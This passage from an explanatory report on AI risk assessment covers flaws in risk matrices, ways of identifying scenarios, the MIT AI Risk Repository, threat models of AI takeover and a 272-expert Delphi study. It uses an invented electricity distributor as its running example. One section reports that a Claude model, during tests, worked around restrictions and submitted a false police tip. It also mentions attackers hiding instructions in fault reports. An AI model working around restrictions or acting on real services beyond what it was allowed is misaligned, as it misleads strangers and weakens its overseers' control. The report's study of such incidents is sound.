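It is less clear how often a matrix ranks risks wrongly. Vatanpour and colleagues chose infected blood because Canada had data on how common each infection was, and likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Even so, the matrix put the 12 real infections into low and medium groups without a reversal. The researchers found one only after adding four artificial hazards generated from a curve they had fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their calculated risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were well below that of a real virus in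 the low group. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. Their matrix used logarithmic bands, which may have helped, and 12 infections are too few to show how well a matrix would rank other lists.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a 2014 paper, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel checked matrices from the petroleum industry against Cox's rules. They found 527 petroleum-engineering papers that mentioned risk matrices and kept those published since 2000 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. After they removed repeated examples, 30 remained. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a rare, very costly outcome in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than outcomes in red cells.

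Their main example comes from a published assessment of a drilling operation in which fluid might leak out of the well.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score | Score with both scales reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

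With the usual scales, where 6 is worst, fluid losses come first and the blowout last. Some companies number their scales the other way, so that 1 is worst and the lowest product has priority. The last column applies that convention to the same estimates, and the blowout moves to first place. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in a petroleum engineers' magazine, reports that 5 of the 30 papers used these descending scales, and that small changes to the band boundaries can also reorder the list.

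The top cost band matters even more than the direction of the scale. "Over $20 million" covers both a $21 million blowout and one on the scale of BP's Macondo disaster, which Thomas and colleagues put at $50 billion. A 5% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $2.5 billion, hundreds of times larger than any loss the other two outcomes could produce.

The review covers examples that enthusiasts chose to publish, so it cannot show how oil companies make decisions or whether bad matrices led to accidents. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Cox had found little rigorous research on this. A lack of studies doesn't show that matrices make decisions worse. In a footnote, Thomas and colleagues allow that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any method that gets people to discuss risks will help.

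Krisper is more critical of matrices. He lists 24 problems, grouped by the stage at which they arise, from choosing which factors to rate through to making the decision. He recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods, and his group is developing a tool of that kind. Some of the problems are specific to grids, such as arbitrary thresholds between ratings. Others affect any method, which Krisper acknowledges for forgotten factors and which is also true of biased estimates. *Risk matrix input data biases*, a statistical study of matrices from industry, found that people rated likelihoods too close to the middle of the scale and consequences too high. Inflated consequences will inflate the results of a formula too.

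### How people read a matrix

When Bratvold presented the petroleum review at a conference, practitioners defended matrices as good communication tools, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested that belief in two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021).

In the first experiment, participants saw two imaginary flood risks on a standard matrix, on a matrix with square cells, on a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or in a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two risks had fallen further in likelihood. Average scores were between 7.2 and 7.75 in all four groups. Only the logarithmic matrix group scored significantly higher than the paragraph group, and the difference was small.

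The second experiment varied the labels. The researchers told all participants that each band stood for a likelihood or impact five times as large as the one before. Some participants saw bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.61 out of 18 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.39 with the 1-to-625 labels. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the axis. The 1-to-625 labels also helped participants who saw only text, so most of the benefit came from the numbers rather than the picture.

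Most participants were not used to matrices and saw only one or two risks at a time. A board looking at 30 scenarios might benefit more from a matrix than they did. But even with the better labels, participants got over 40% of the comparisons wrong, which is a poor result for a format valued mainly for its clarity.

Colour can also mislead. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports in a leaflet that people, highly numerate people most of all, favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. It therefore advises against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. This bias could lead the distributor's board to pay for a safeguard that cuts a likelihood from 5.1% to 4.9%, because the cell changes colour, and refuse one that cuts it from 4.9% to 1.1%.

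### The case for keeping them

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts all of Cox's criticisms and still recommends the method. He says a matrix is quick, keeps a workshop focused, gives some consistency and prompts a discussion that can be more useful than the rating. He argues that most of the faults appear only when people use a matrix on its own, and that a manager choosing safeguards should also compare their costs and benefits. He adds that once a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Talbot helped to build a risk-assessment platform, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument is reasonable.

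The strongest claim for matrices is that they prompt discussion. To place the heatwave attack on a grid, the distributor's engineers and security staff have to agree on what happens, how many people die and over what period. They may discover that they had different events in mind. Vatanpour and colleagues also defend matrices as a way to start such a conversation, provided the result is not treated as the decision.

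A matrix is quick to use, which helps when the list of risks is long. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for two jobs that don't require an exact order: a coarse sift early in a project and, later, deciding which level of management should review each risk.

It is more doubtful that different teams would rate the same risk consistently. Talbot expects them to reach similar ratings if they have precise descriptions of the risks and bands, but Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard on the "significant variation between raters". Talbot is also wrong that adding the two scores gives the same practical results as multiplying them. Multiplying ranks risk X above risk Y, 8 to 5, while adding gives both a 6.

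Agreement between teams also does not show that their ratings are accurate. Weather forecasters can check their ratings because they get new outcomes all the time. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) offers a method for scoring matrix-based warnings against what happened, using rainfall in Sydney as an example. But the distributor would need many regional blackouts to check its 3% estimate.

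### What better design can fix

Much of the criticism is about poor design, which an organisation can correct fairly easily. It can use logarithmic bands, add scores instead of multiplying them, and label the axes with the real quantities. It can also state the time horizon in the title, because matrices usually leave it out, as Talbot notes. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests showing uncertainty with error bars. An estimate of "1% to 10%" then appears as a line across several bands instead of a point in one.

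Other faults remain however the matrix is redesigned. Ratings in a matrix cannot be added up, so a board cannot total 20 medium risks and compare them with one high risk. For the same reason, staff can lower a score by dividing a scenario into smaller ones, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". Suppose the distributor's staff replace the heatwave attack, at 18%, with six attacks at 3% each, each through a different weak point. Under the illustrative scheme, the original entry scored 6 and each new one scores 4, even though the city is no safer.

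The hardest fault to fix is in the cell where the lowest likelihood band meets an open-ended top severity band. In the illustrative scheme, that cell holds both Risk Y, with 900,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people, with 0.01 expected deaths. Both score 5, although Risk Y's expected death toll is 90 million times as large. The most extreme AI scenarios are likely to fall in this cell, so a matrix is least informative about the risks that a catastrophe assessment is meant to find.

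An organisation can replace the open-ended severity band, "10,000 or more", with six tenfold bands, because there are only about eight billion people. Likelihood is harder to divide because it has no natural floor, and for a new AI system nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of disaster from a 0.001% chance. Adding likelihood bands would not help anyone choose between those two figures.

For this reason, the UK Ministry of Defence is right to advise against relying on a matrix alone for high-consequence issues. Staff can use the grid to flag every scenario in the top severity band, whatever its likelihood, and then write out a range for each one or build a probability model. The ranges may be very wide and still show the board which risk to deal with first. Suppose staff can say only that Risk Y has a likelihood between 0.01% and 2% and would kill between one million and 100 million people.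 The expected toll is then between 100 and two million deaths. Even the bottom of that range is five times the 20 expected deaths of Risk X.

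## Compiling the list: the MIT repository and a review of existential threat models

A matrix can rank only the scenarios that people have already thought of. The electricity distributor's staff thought of three, and neither the Australian form nor any colouring of the grid would show whether they had missed others. They could look for more by reasoning systematically about their own project or by searching the long lists of AI risks that researchers have published.

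### Forwards from a cause, backwards from a harm

Koessler and Schuett looked for risk assessment methods suited to AI, starting with those in IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, and adding others popular in other industries. They excluded methods that suit only business losses and looked for ones that work for rare, extreme events. For identifying risks, they kept scenario analysis, the fishbone method and taxonomies.

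*Scenario analysis* starts with a situation and works forwards to its possible consequences. The distributor's staff could start with their favourite safeguard, the engineer who confirms every switching action. In the first year, she checks each request against the work record. The agent is nearly always right, so by the third year she approves most requests within seconds. Because the job looks easy, her managers cut the night shift from three engineers to one. Then a storm causes 300 faults in an hour, and she approves the agent's requests in batches, including one for a circuit that runs through a flooded street with people in the water.

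The *fishbone method* works backwards from a harm to its possible causes. A team writes the harm at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and fills in the bones by repeatedly asking "how might that occur?" If the harm is a region without power for weeks, the portfolio already lists one cause, a faulty update that disables every agent. Another is an ordinary storm that blacks out the region, including the data centre that runs the agent and the phone masts that carry its commands. The agent then cannot restore the power it needs to run, and few people can still do so by hand. No AI system malfunctions in this scenario, so a team that only asked how the agent could go wrong would probably miss it.

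Koessler and Schuett recommend working both backwards and forwards. Working backwards requires a harm that somebody has already named, and working forwards can branch endlessly. A premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed, is another way of working backwards. Koessler and Schuett have more doubts about fault trees and event trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace failures backwards and forwards. On their own, these may be too simple for AI catastrophes, which involve economic and political events as well as broken components.

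*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a template for reasoning forwards from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then maps the steps in between as a flowchart, which is useful because each step is a place where a safeguard could stop the chain.

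The paper also describes each risk along seven dimensions. Five of them, applied to the distributor's portfolio, give this table.

| Scenario | Intent | Agents involved | Causal path | Who suffers | Order of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-line accident | Unintentional | One | Linear | People in the work itself | First |
| Heatwave attack | Intentional | One | Linear | Outsiders | First |
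| Lost-skills blackout | Unintentional | Several | Non-linear | Outsiders | Second: it follows from the staff cuts |

No row covers a risk that is intentional and involves several agents. But an attacker who broke into the vendor's systems could send a malicious update to every distributor at once, and could time it for the coldest night of the year. This scenario belongs in the portfolio and may well be worse than the heatwave attack.

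Chin's other two dimensions are whether a human or an AI causes the harm, and whether the AI fails at something people want or succeeds at something they don't. They reveal another gap, because the agent doesn't competently do the wrong thing in any of the three scenarios. For example, an agent judged on its average restoration time could learn to leave a remote nursing home until last.

### What a checklist misses

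A checklist is a standard set of questions, open or closed. Koessler and Schuett treat checklists as a way to evaluate risks rather than find them. They think checklists are most useful for routine decisions that look harmless one at a time but add up, because staff can use them to decide without waiting for a central risk team. They only "encourage" checklists, but "strongly recommend" taxonomies.

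Koessler and Schuett knew of two checklists for the most extreme AI risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote one in 2022 for judging how a research project might affect existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, drafted the other, which covers catastrophic risks. It is closer to what the distributor needs because developers can go through it before they build or deploy a system. Koessler and Schuett call it a starting point. The other AI checklists they found cover harms to society in general, such as unfairness.

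A checklist cannot reveal a risk that its writers did not foresee, and it records answers as of a single date. In year one, the distributor can truthfully answer yes to "Can a person override the agent?" By year eight, the people who could do it may have left. It would be better to ask who last switched the network by hand, and when. Separate questions about overrides and dependence on a single vendor can also miss the combination of the two.

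The distributor would do best to write its scenarios first and then use a checklist to catch omissions, because a team that starts with the checklist is likely to stop looking for scenarios once it has answered the last question.

### How MIT's researchers built the repository

A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, so a team that finds a category empty can ask what it has overlooked. Some taxonomies are conceptual, such as the common division into misuse, accidents and structural risks, which come from economic and political pressures rather than from one person's malice or mistake. Other taxonomies are empirical, meaning that researchers collect examples first and then group them.

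The AI Risk Repository, from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a large empirical taxonomy that classifies risks listed in other taxonomies. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The percentages below come from an earlier version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

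The researchers searched academic databases and selected documents using rules they had set in advance. They then asked the people who wrote those documents what was missing, and followed citations in both directions. This produced 43 documents, and they had added another 22 by March 2025. For each risk they recorded a quotation and a page number, so anybody can check an entry against its source.

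To sort the entries, they picked the existing classification that fitted best, tried to place every risk in it, changed the categories where that failed, and repeated the process. The repository needed two taxonomies because some sources classify risks by how they arise and others by what they do. For example, the heading "Diffusion of responsibility" does not fit naturally in a list that includes "Noisy Training Data".

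The *causal taxonomy* gives each risk three codes:

| Code | Shares of entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk | Human 39%, AI 41%, other or unclear 20% |
| Whether the outcome was expected by whoever was pursuing the goal | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, not specified 31% |
| When it occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, not specified 25% |

The *domain taxonomy* has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The last column of the next table gives an invented example of what the distributor might list under each domain.

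| Domain | Share of entries | Share of documents | A prompt for the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% | The agent restores power more slowly in districts with poor data. |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% | An attacker hides instructions in fault reports. |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% | The agent tells a household that a fallen line is dead. |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% | Criminals use another AI system to plan an attack on the grid. |
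| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% | Engineers stop checking what the agent proposes. |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 76% | The regulator has nobody who can inspect the agent. |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% | The agent trusts an out-of-date work record. |

The strongest argument for using a merged list is that individual frameworks leave out so much. The average document mentioned risks from 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. Some of the documents were narrow on purpose, but an organisation that adopts one framework because it is well known will probably miss the risks it omits.

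### Cutting 1,612 entries down to a working list

The database is a free spreadsheet that users can copy and filter by either taxonomy or both. The distributor might keep five subdomains: attacks on AI systems, overreliance, loss of human agency, lack of capability or robustness, and multi-agent risks. In the earlier version, these contain about 26% of the entries, or some 420. If the staff also keep only the risks that occur after deployment, about 260 remain, assuming those risks are as common in these subdomains as in the whole database.

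Filtering for "after deployment", the second filter, would remove irrelevant entries but also hide roughly 100 that have no timing code and may still matter to a power company. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, so an entry has no timing code when the original author was vague about timing. The distributor should keep these entries when filtering, then remove any irrelevant ones by hand and note the reason.

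Many entries will also repeat one another, and many are headings rather than scenarios. The staff have to turn a heading like "Diffusion of responsibility" into a specific scenario, such as one in which the agent stops restoring supply at three in the morning, the control room and the vendor each assume the other is watching it, and a hospital's generator runs out of fuel. This takes local knowledge that a general database cannot contain. A few people who know the network could sensibly spend a day on 50 well-chosen entries before anyone tries to read all 260.

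The lost-skills blackout shows how a serious scenario can be split across subdomains. The departure of the engineers fits loss of human agency, the faulty update fits lack of robustness, and the simultaneous failure of neighbouring companies comes closest to multi-agent risks. If a different colleague covered each subdomain, perhaps nobody would combine these parts into one scenario.

### Ninety-five routes to an existential catastrophe

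The repository covers risks ranging from offensive text to extinction. A second project, run by MIT FutureTech and two non-profits, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute, covers only the most extreme risks. Their *Solving the Right Problem* describes a systematic review of threat models, which are accounts of the causal steps by which AI could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

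The team registered its protocol in advance. It took its first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, and asked experts to suggest others, including book chapters and blog posts. A qualifying document must propose or substantially develop a threat model or a way of classifying threat models. The team excludes work that merely cites other people's models, work that assumes the threat and discusses only remedies, and work on harms such as bias with no link to an existential outcome.

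A Ukrainian news article in Russian, *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ* ("95 scenarios of existential risks connected with AI"), gives the results. From 3,184 documents the researchers kept 58, and in these they found 95 scenarios, which they sorted into eight categories and three broader groups:

- AI systems gain control over the future. One system may dominate, several may coordinate, or people may hand over authority bit by bit until they cannot take it back.
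- A few people hold power through AI, for example in a totalitarian regime or after machines have displaced most workers.
- AI increases people's capacity for destruction, through dangerous new technologies or automated war.

(The article also gives a number of scenarios for each group, but the three numbers add up to only 64, so they are no guide to the size of the groups.)

The researchers wrote out a sequence of events for each family of scenarios. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a co-author, told reporters that experts could then judge how realistic each step is and watch for early signs. This makes the sequences more useful than a list of headings. Two people who disagree about whether AI could end civilisation may agree on the first four steps and differ only on the fifth, which they can then investigate.

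A review that selects documents with causal steps will avoid the vaguest accounts, but even well-described steps can still be guesses. According to a summary in Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Chin, who takes these risks seriously, also complains that most accounts are vague and lack concrete steps.

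Most of the 95 scenarios are of little direct use to a power company, since nothing in its plan would end civilisation. The gradual handover of authority is an exception, because the distributor is proposing a small version of it by handing switching to an agent and dismissing its engineers.

### Testing the lists on a false police tip

One way to judge these lists is to ask whether they would have helped a team anticipate a real incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic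 called the overall impact minimal. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police objected to the two months it took to detect and report the incident.

In the MIT repository, the cause is an AI system and the outcome is unintentional. Timing is harder to code because Anthropic was running the model itself, not serving a customer. A team preparing for a launch could easily filter out risks that arise in the developer's own tests. Assessing risks earlier would help. In the expert survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 94% of respondents thought that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should assess risks even before training a model.

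The subdomain is also debatable. "False or misleading information" fits the tip itself, but Slattery and colleagues describe that subdomain mainly as users coming to believe something untrue, and a detective reading a tip is not a user. If a model works around a restriction, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" might fit. A plain mistake would belong under "lack of capability or robustness". The repository can therefore classify the incident, but a reader would not think of a police tip line from any of these descriptions.

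The review of existential threats would not have helped, because its rules exclude an event this small.

Forward reasoning would probably have worked better. A developer's staff could start from the fact that a model under test has live internet access and can therefore fill in web forms. Some forms, such as police tips, benefit claims and gas leak reports, cause strangers to act, and those strangers do not know that a test is under way. The staff could work this out in fifteen minutes without guessing which city's police would be involved. This reasoning leads directly to a remedy, which is to block submissions or give the model copies of the websites. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

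The distributor can apply the same reasoning to its own trials. Engineers might test the agent on a copy of the switching system that still sends text messages to real crews. If the agent then tells a crew that a line is dead, the crew cannot tell that the line is dead only in the simulation.

This analysis benefits from hindsight. Almost any incident can fit into one of twenty-four broad categories once it has happened, and the forward chain is easy to write once its end is known. A fairer test would have two teams write scenarios for the same system, one with the repository and one without, and compare their lists with the incidents of the following year.

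### Why a common entry is not a likely event

The repository's counts cannot be used as even a first estimate of likelihood. Lack of capability or robustness has 9% of the entries and competitive dynamics has 1%, but this does not mean that the first is nine times as probable. The figures below show why. The last column is a rough calculation from the rounded percentages for 1,612 entries and 65 documents.

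| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Entries per document that mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | About 15 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% | About 6 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | About 4 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% | About 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 3% | 41% | About 2 |

Multi-agent risks and inequality have the same share of entries. But about 27 documents mention inequality, while only about three mention multi-agent risks, which they divide into very fine categories. Broader headings in those three documents would have lowered the share for multi-agent risks without any change in the danger.

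*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a catalogue of 55 threats for insurers, acknowledges this problem and says that its total partly reflects how finely it divides threats. Several entries overlap. For example, hidden instructions of the kind used in the heatwave attack have one entry, and AI "worms", which are largely a way of spreading such instructions, have another. The catalogue separates them because threats that look alike to a security engineer can fall under different insurance policies. Systemic and aggregated losses, where many organisations are hit together, get one of the 55 entries. That entry would include the lost-skills blackout, which has by far the highest death toll in the distributor's portfolio.

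Counting documents instead of entries keeps a finely divided risk from being counted many times, but other distortions remain. Authors read one another, so a scenario that one person invented can appear in 20 frameworks with no new evidence behind it. They also write about what they can study and what readers currently worry about. Most importantly, a framework lists a risk because it could happen, which doesn't show how likely it is. Estimating a probability would require knowing how many systems were in use, for how long, and how often the harm followed, and frameworks don't provide that information, however many are counted. *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ* reports that the researchers give the same warning about their own categories.

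Expert judgement does not match the entry counts either. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought five risks, including dangerous capabilities, were more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic even with safeguards. Each of these risks accounts for only 3% to 5% of the repository's entries.

The counts are still useful for finding omissions. If more than half of the frameworks mention a subdomain and the distributor's portfolio has nothing in it, the staff should either add a scenario or write down why the risk does not apply. They should also check rarely mentioned subdomains, which are easy to miss because so few documents bring them up. Only 5% mention how several AI agents might fail together, for example.

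## Scoring 24 AI risks over five years: the Delphi study of 272 experts

The MIT repository sorts AI risks into 24 subdomains but gives no likelihood for any of them. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the likelihoods and published the results in June 2026. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study's threshold for a catastrophe is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

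### Who answered, and how

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Saeri and colleagues ran rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. In the later rounds, the survey form contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

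Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 people invited through the two channels the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey.

The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities, while only 12 people worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. Many of the experts are among the paper's 188 authors. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

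Experts rated the likelihood and severity of only the risks they knew about, so far fewer than 272 experts contributed to each figure. Lack of transparency had 163 raters, weapons and cyberattacks had 84, and environmental harm had 34.

### A hundred points across five levels

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. This is better than asking for a single severity, because most risks can lead to very different amounts of harm. The electricity distributor's staff put the heatwave attack at 80 deaths, but the same attack could kill nobody or 2,000 people, and dividing points among levels can show that range.

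MIT FutureTech publishes the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Four of them appear here in condensed form.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to a city-wide power cut | Election interference |
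| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause more than one kind of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. On this scale, the live-line accident and the heatwave attack are both "substantial", although one kills two people and the other 80. The lost-skills blackout is "severe". None of the distributor's three scenarios would count towards the study's headline finding.

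The experts filled in the scale twice. In the *business-as-usual* case, governments and organisations continue their current efforts on AI risk but add nothing. In the *pragmatic-mitigations* case, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored the answers. They admit that experts may therefore have imagined different policies, with one including a licensing law, for example, and another only better testing.

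### The five highest scores

The study ranks risks by expected severity, a weighted average that MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. Each severity level has a number, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and the average weights each number by the share of points its level received. A risk with half its points on "substantial" and half on "severe" would score 3.5.

These are the five risks with the highest scores, in order, with the average probability of the catastrophic level.

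| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The third, fourth and fifth risks score 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44, so their order means little. The 95% intervals for the average probability of catastrophe are 15.1% to 27.5% for cyberattacks and weapons, 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization, and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far such experts might be from the truth.

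Expected severity is calculated by doing arithmetic on ranks, so a step from "severe" to "catastrophic" adds no more to the score than a step from "minor" to "substantial". The top five therefore leaves out some of the most likely catastrophes. The experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, well above the figure for false information, but this risk is not in the top five. An organisation that cares mainly about catastrophes should sort the list by the catastrophic column.

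Pragmatic mitigations lowered expected severity for every risk. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), cyberattacks and weapons (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%.

The probability for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, and the probability for AI that pursues its own goals fell by eight. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that starts with a high probability also has more room to fall. The drops are therefore weak evidence about where effort would do the most good, and the survey did not ask whether any particular safeguard would work.

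### What a 21% chance of "catastrophe" covers

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by reporting a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The article later gives the full definition, but its opening sentence presents the experts' 21% estimate as the probability of mass death. The experts gave one number for all ten kinds of harm together, so no one can work out the probability of a million deaths from it.

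Financial loss is by far the easiest way for a risk to count as catastrophic. In comments that Saeri and colleagues published, experts on fraud and cyberattacks refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On that reading, many smaller losses can add up to a catastrophe, and one expert writes that AI-assisted scams have already passed the threshold. Another calculates that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would also qualify, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Other experts may have pictured one sudden disaster, in which case the average combines answers to two different questions.

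This ambiguity may partly explain the 12% for environmental harm. It is hard to describe how data centres could devastate a continent's ecology by 2030, but easier to describe how they could cause $100 billion of damage and extra cost. The small number of raters could also explain the figure.

The top level includes both a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, though Saeri and colleagues suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The financial scale also has a gap, because they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. One expert complained that a $50 billion loss has no level.

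### Why the 18 risks cannot be added up

A board told that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe will want to know the chance that at least one of them does. If each chance is exactly 10% and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the risks are not independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures into one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

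Some categories overlap. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes the ability to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and the category for cyberattacks and weapons covers their use. If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed two million people, the same catastrophe would count in both categories.

Other categories are causes rather than outcomes. Peter Slattery, a co-author, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A race could lead a company to skip a safety test, for example, and any resulting deaths would also count under another category. Several experts made similar remarks about governance failure, multi-agent risks and lack of transparency.

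Shared causes can greatly change the total. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a reckless race between developers. If it happens, each of the 18 risks has a 45% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and otherwise a 1.25% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 10%. The table compares this invented case with two extremes.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance that five or more categories turn catastrophic |
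|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 2.8% |
| One shared cause, as above | 36% | 19% |
| Eighteen names for the same event | 10% | 10% |

With the shared cause, at least one catastrophe is less likely than under independence, but five or more at once are nearly seven times as likely. This matters for planning because an emergency service that could cope with one disaster might not cope with five. A board that only lowered the 85% to account for dependence would miss the greater chance of several disasters at once.

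If we don't know how the risks are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The lower limit is the probability of the most likely single risk, because the chance of at least one event can't be smaller than the chance of any one of them. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) cautiously reports the lower limit, "at least a 10 per cent" chance of catastrophe from AI.

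By the same logic, somebody who believed all of the study's averages would have to put the overall chance at 21.5% or higher. But different experts rated different risks, so perhaps nobody believes all of those averages. Saeri and colleagues did not ask anyone for the overall chance.

### What a score for the whole portfolio would need

The simplest remedy is to ask experts directly how likely AI is to cause more than a million deaths, by any route, before a stated date. Each expert then has to think about overlaps between scenarios, and the answer concerns one kind of harm. But the answer doesn't show what to fix, so the organisation still needs the separate scenarios.

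To add scenarios into a total, a team has to define them so that no event counts twice. It should remove causes such as competition from the list of outcomes and ask how likely each outcome is with and without those causes. The same people should answer all the questions, or at least agree on the assumptions. This would be a lot of work for 24 broad categories, and Saeri and colleagues already had to limit the burden on their panel.

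The combined risk is easier to estimate for a single company's portfolio. Two of the distributor's scenarios would kill more than 50 people, the heatwave attack (18%) and the lost-skills blackout (3%). The chance of at least one is between 18% and 21%, and the board can use that range without knowing how the two are related. The range is often this narrow when the list is short and one risk dominates.

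Expected deaths are also simpler to combine, because they can be added even when the events are related. The distributor's three scenarios contribute 0.6, 14.4 and 90 expected deaths, or 105 in total. The sum is valid only if no death is counted in two scenarios and the death tolls account for one disaster making another worse. The same total could come from a few deaths at a time or from many in a single week, so the board should see it beside the separate figures.

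### Reasons to doubt the percentages

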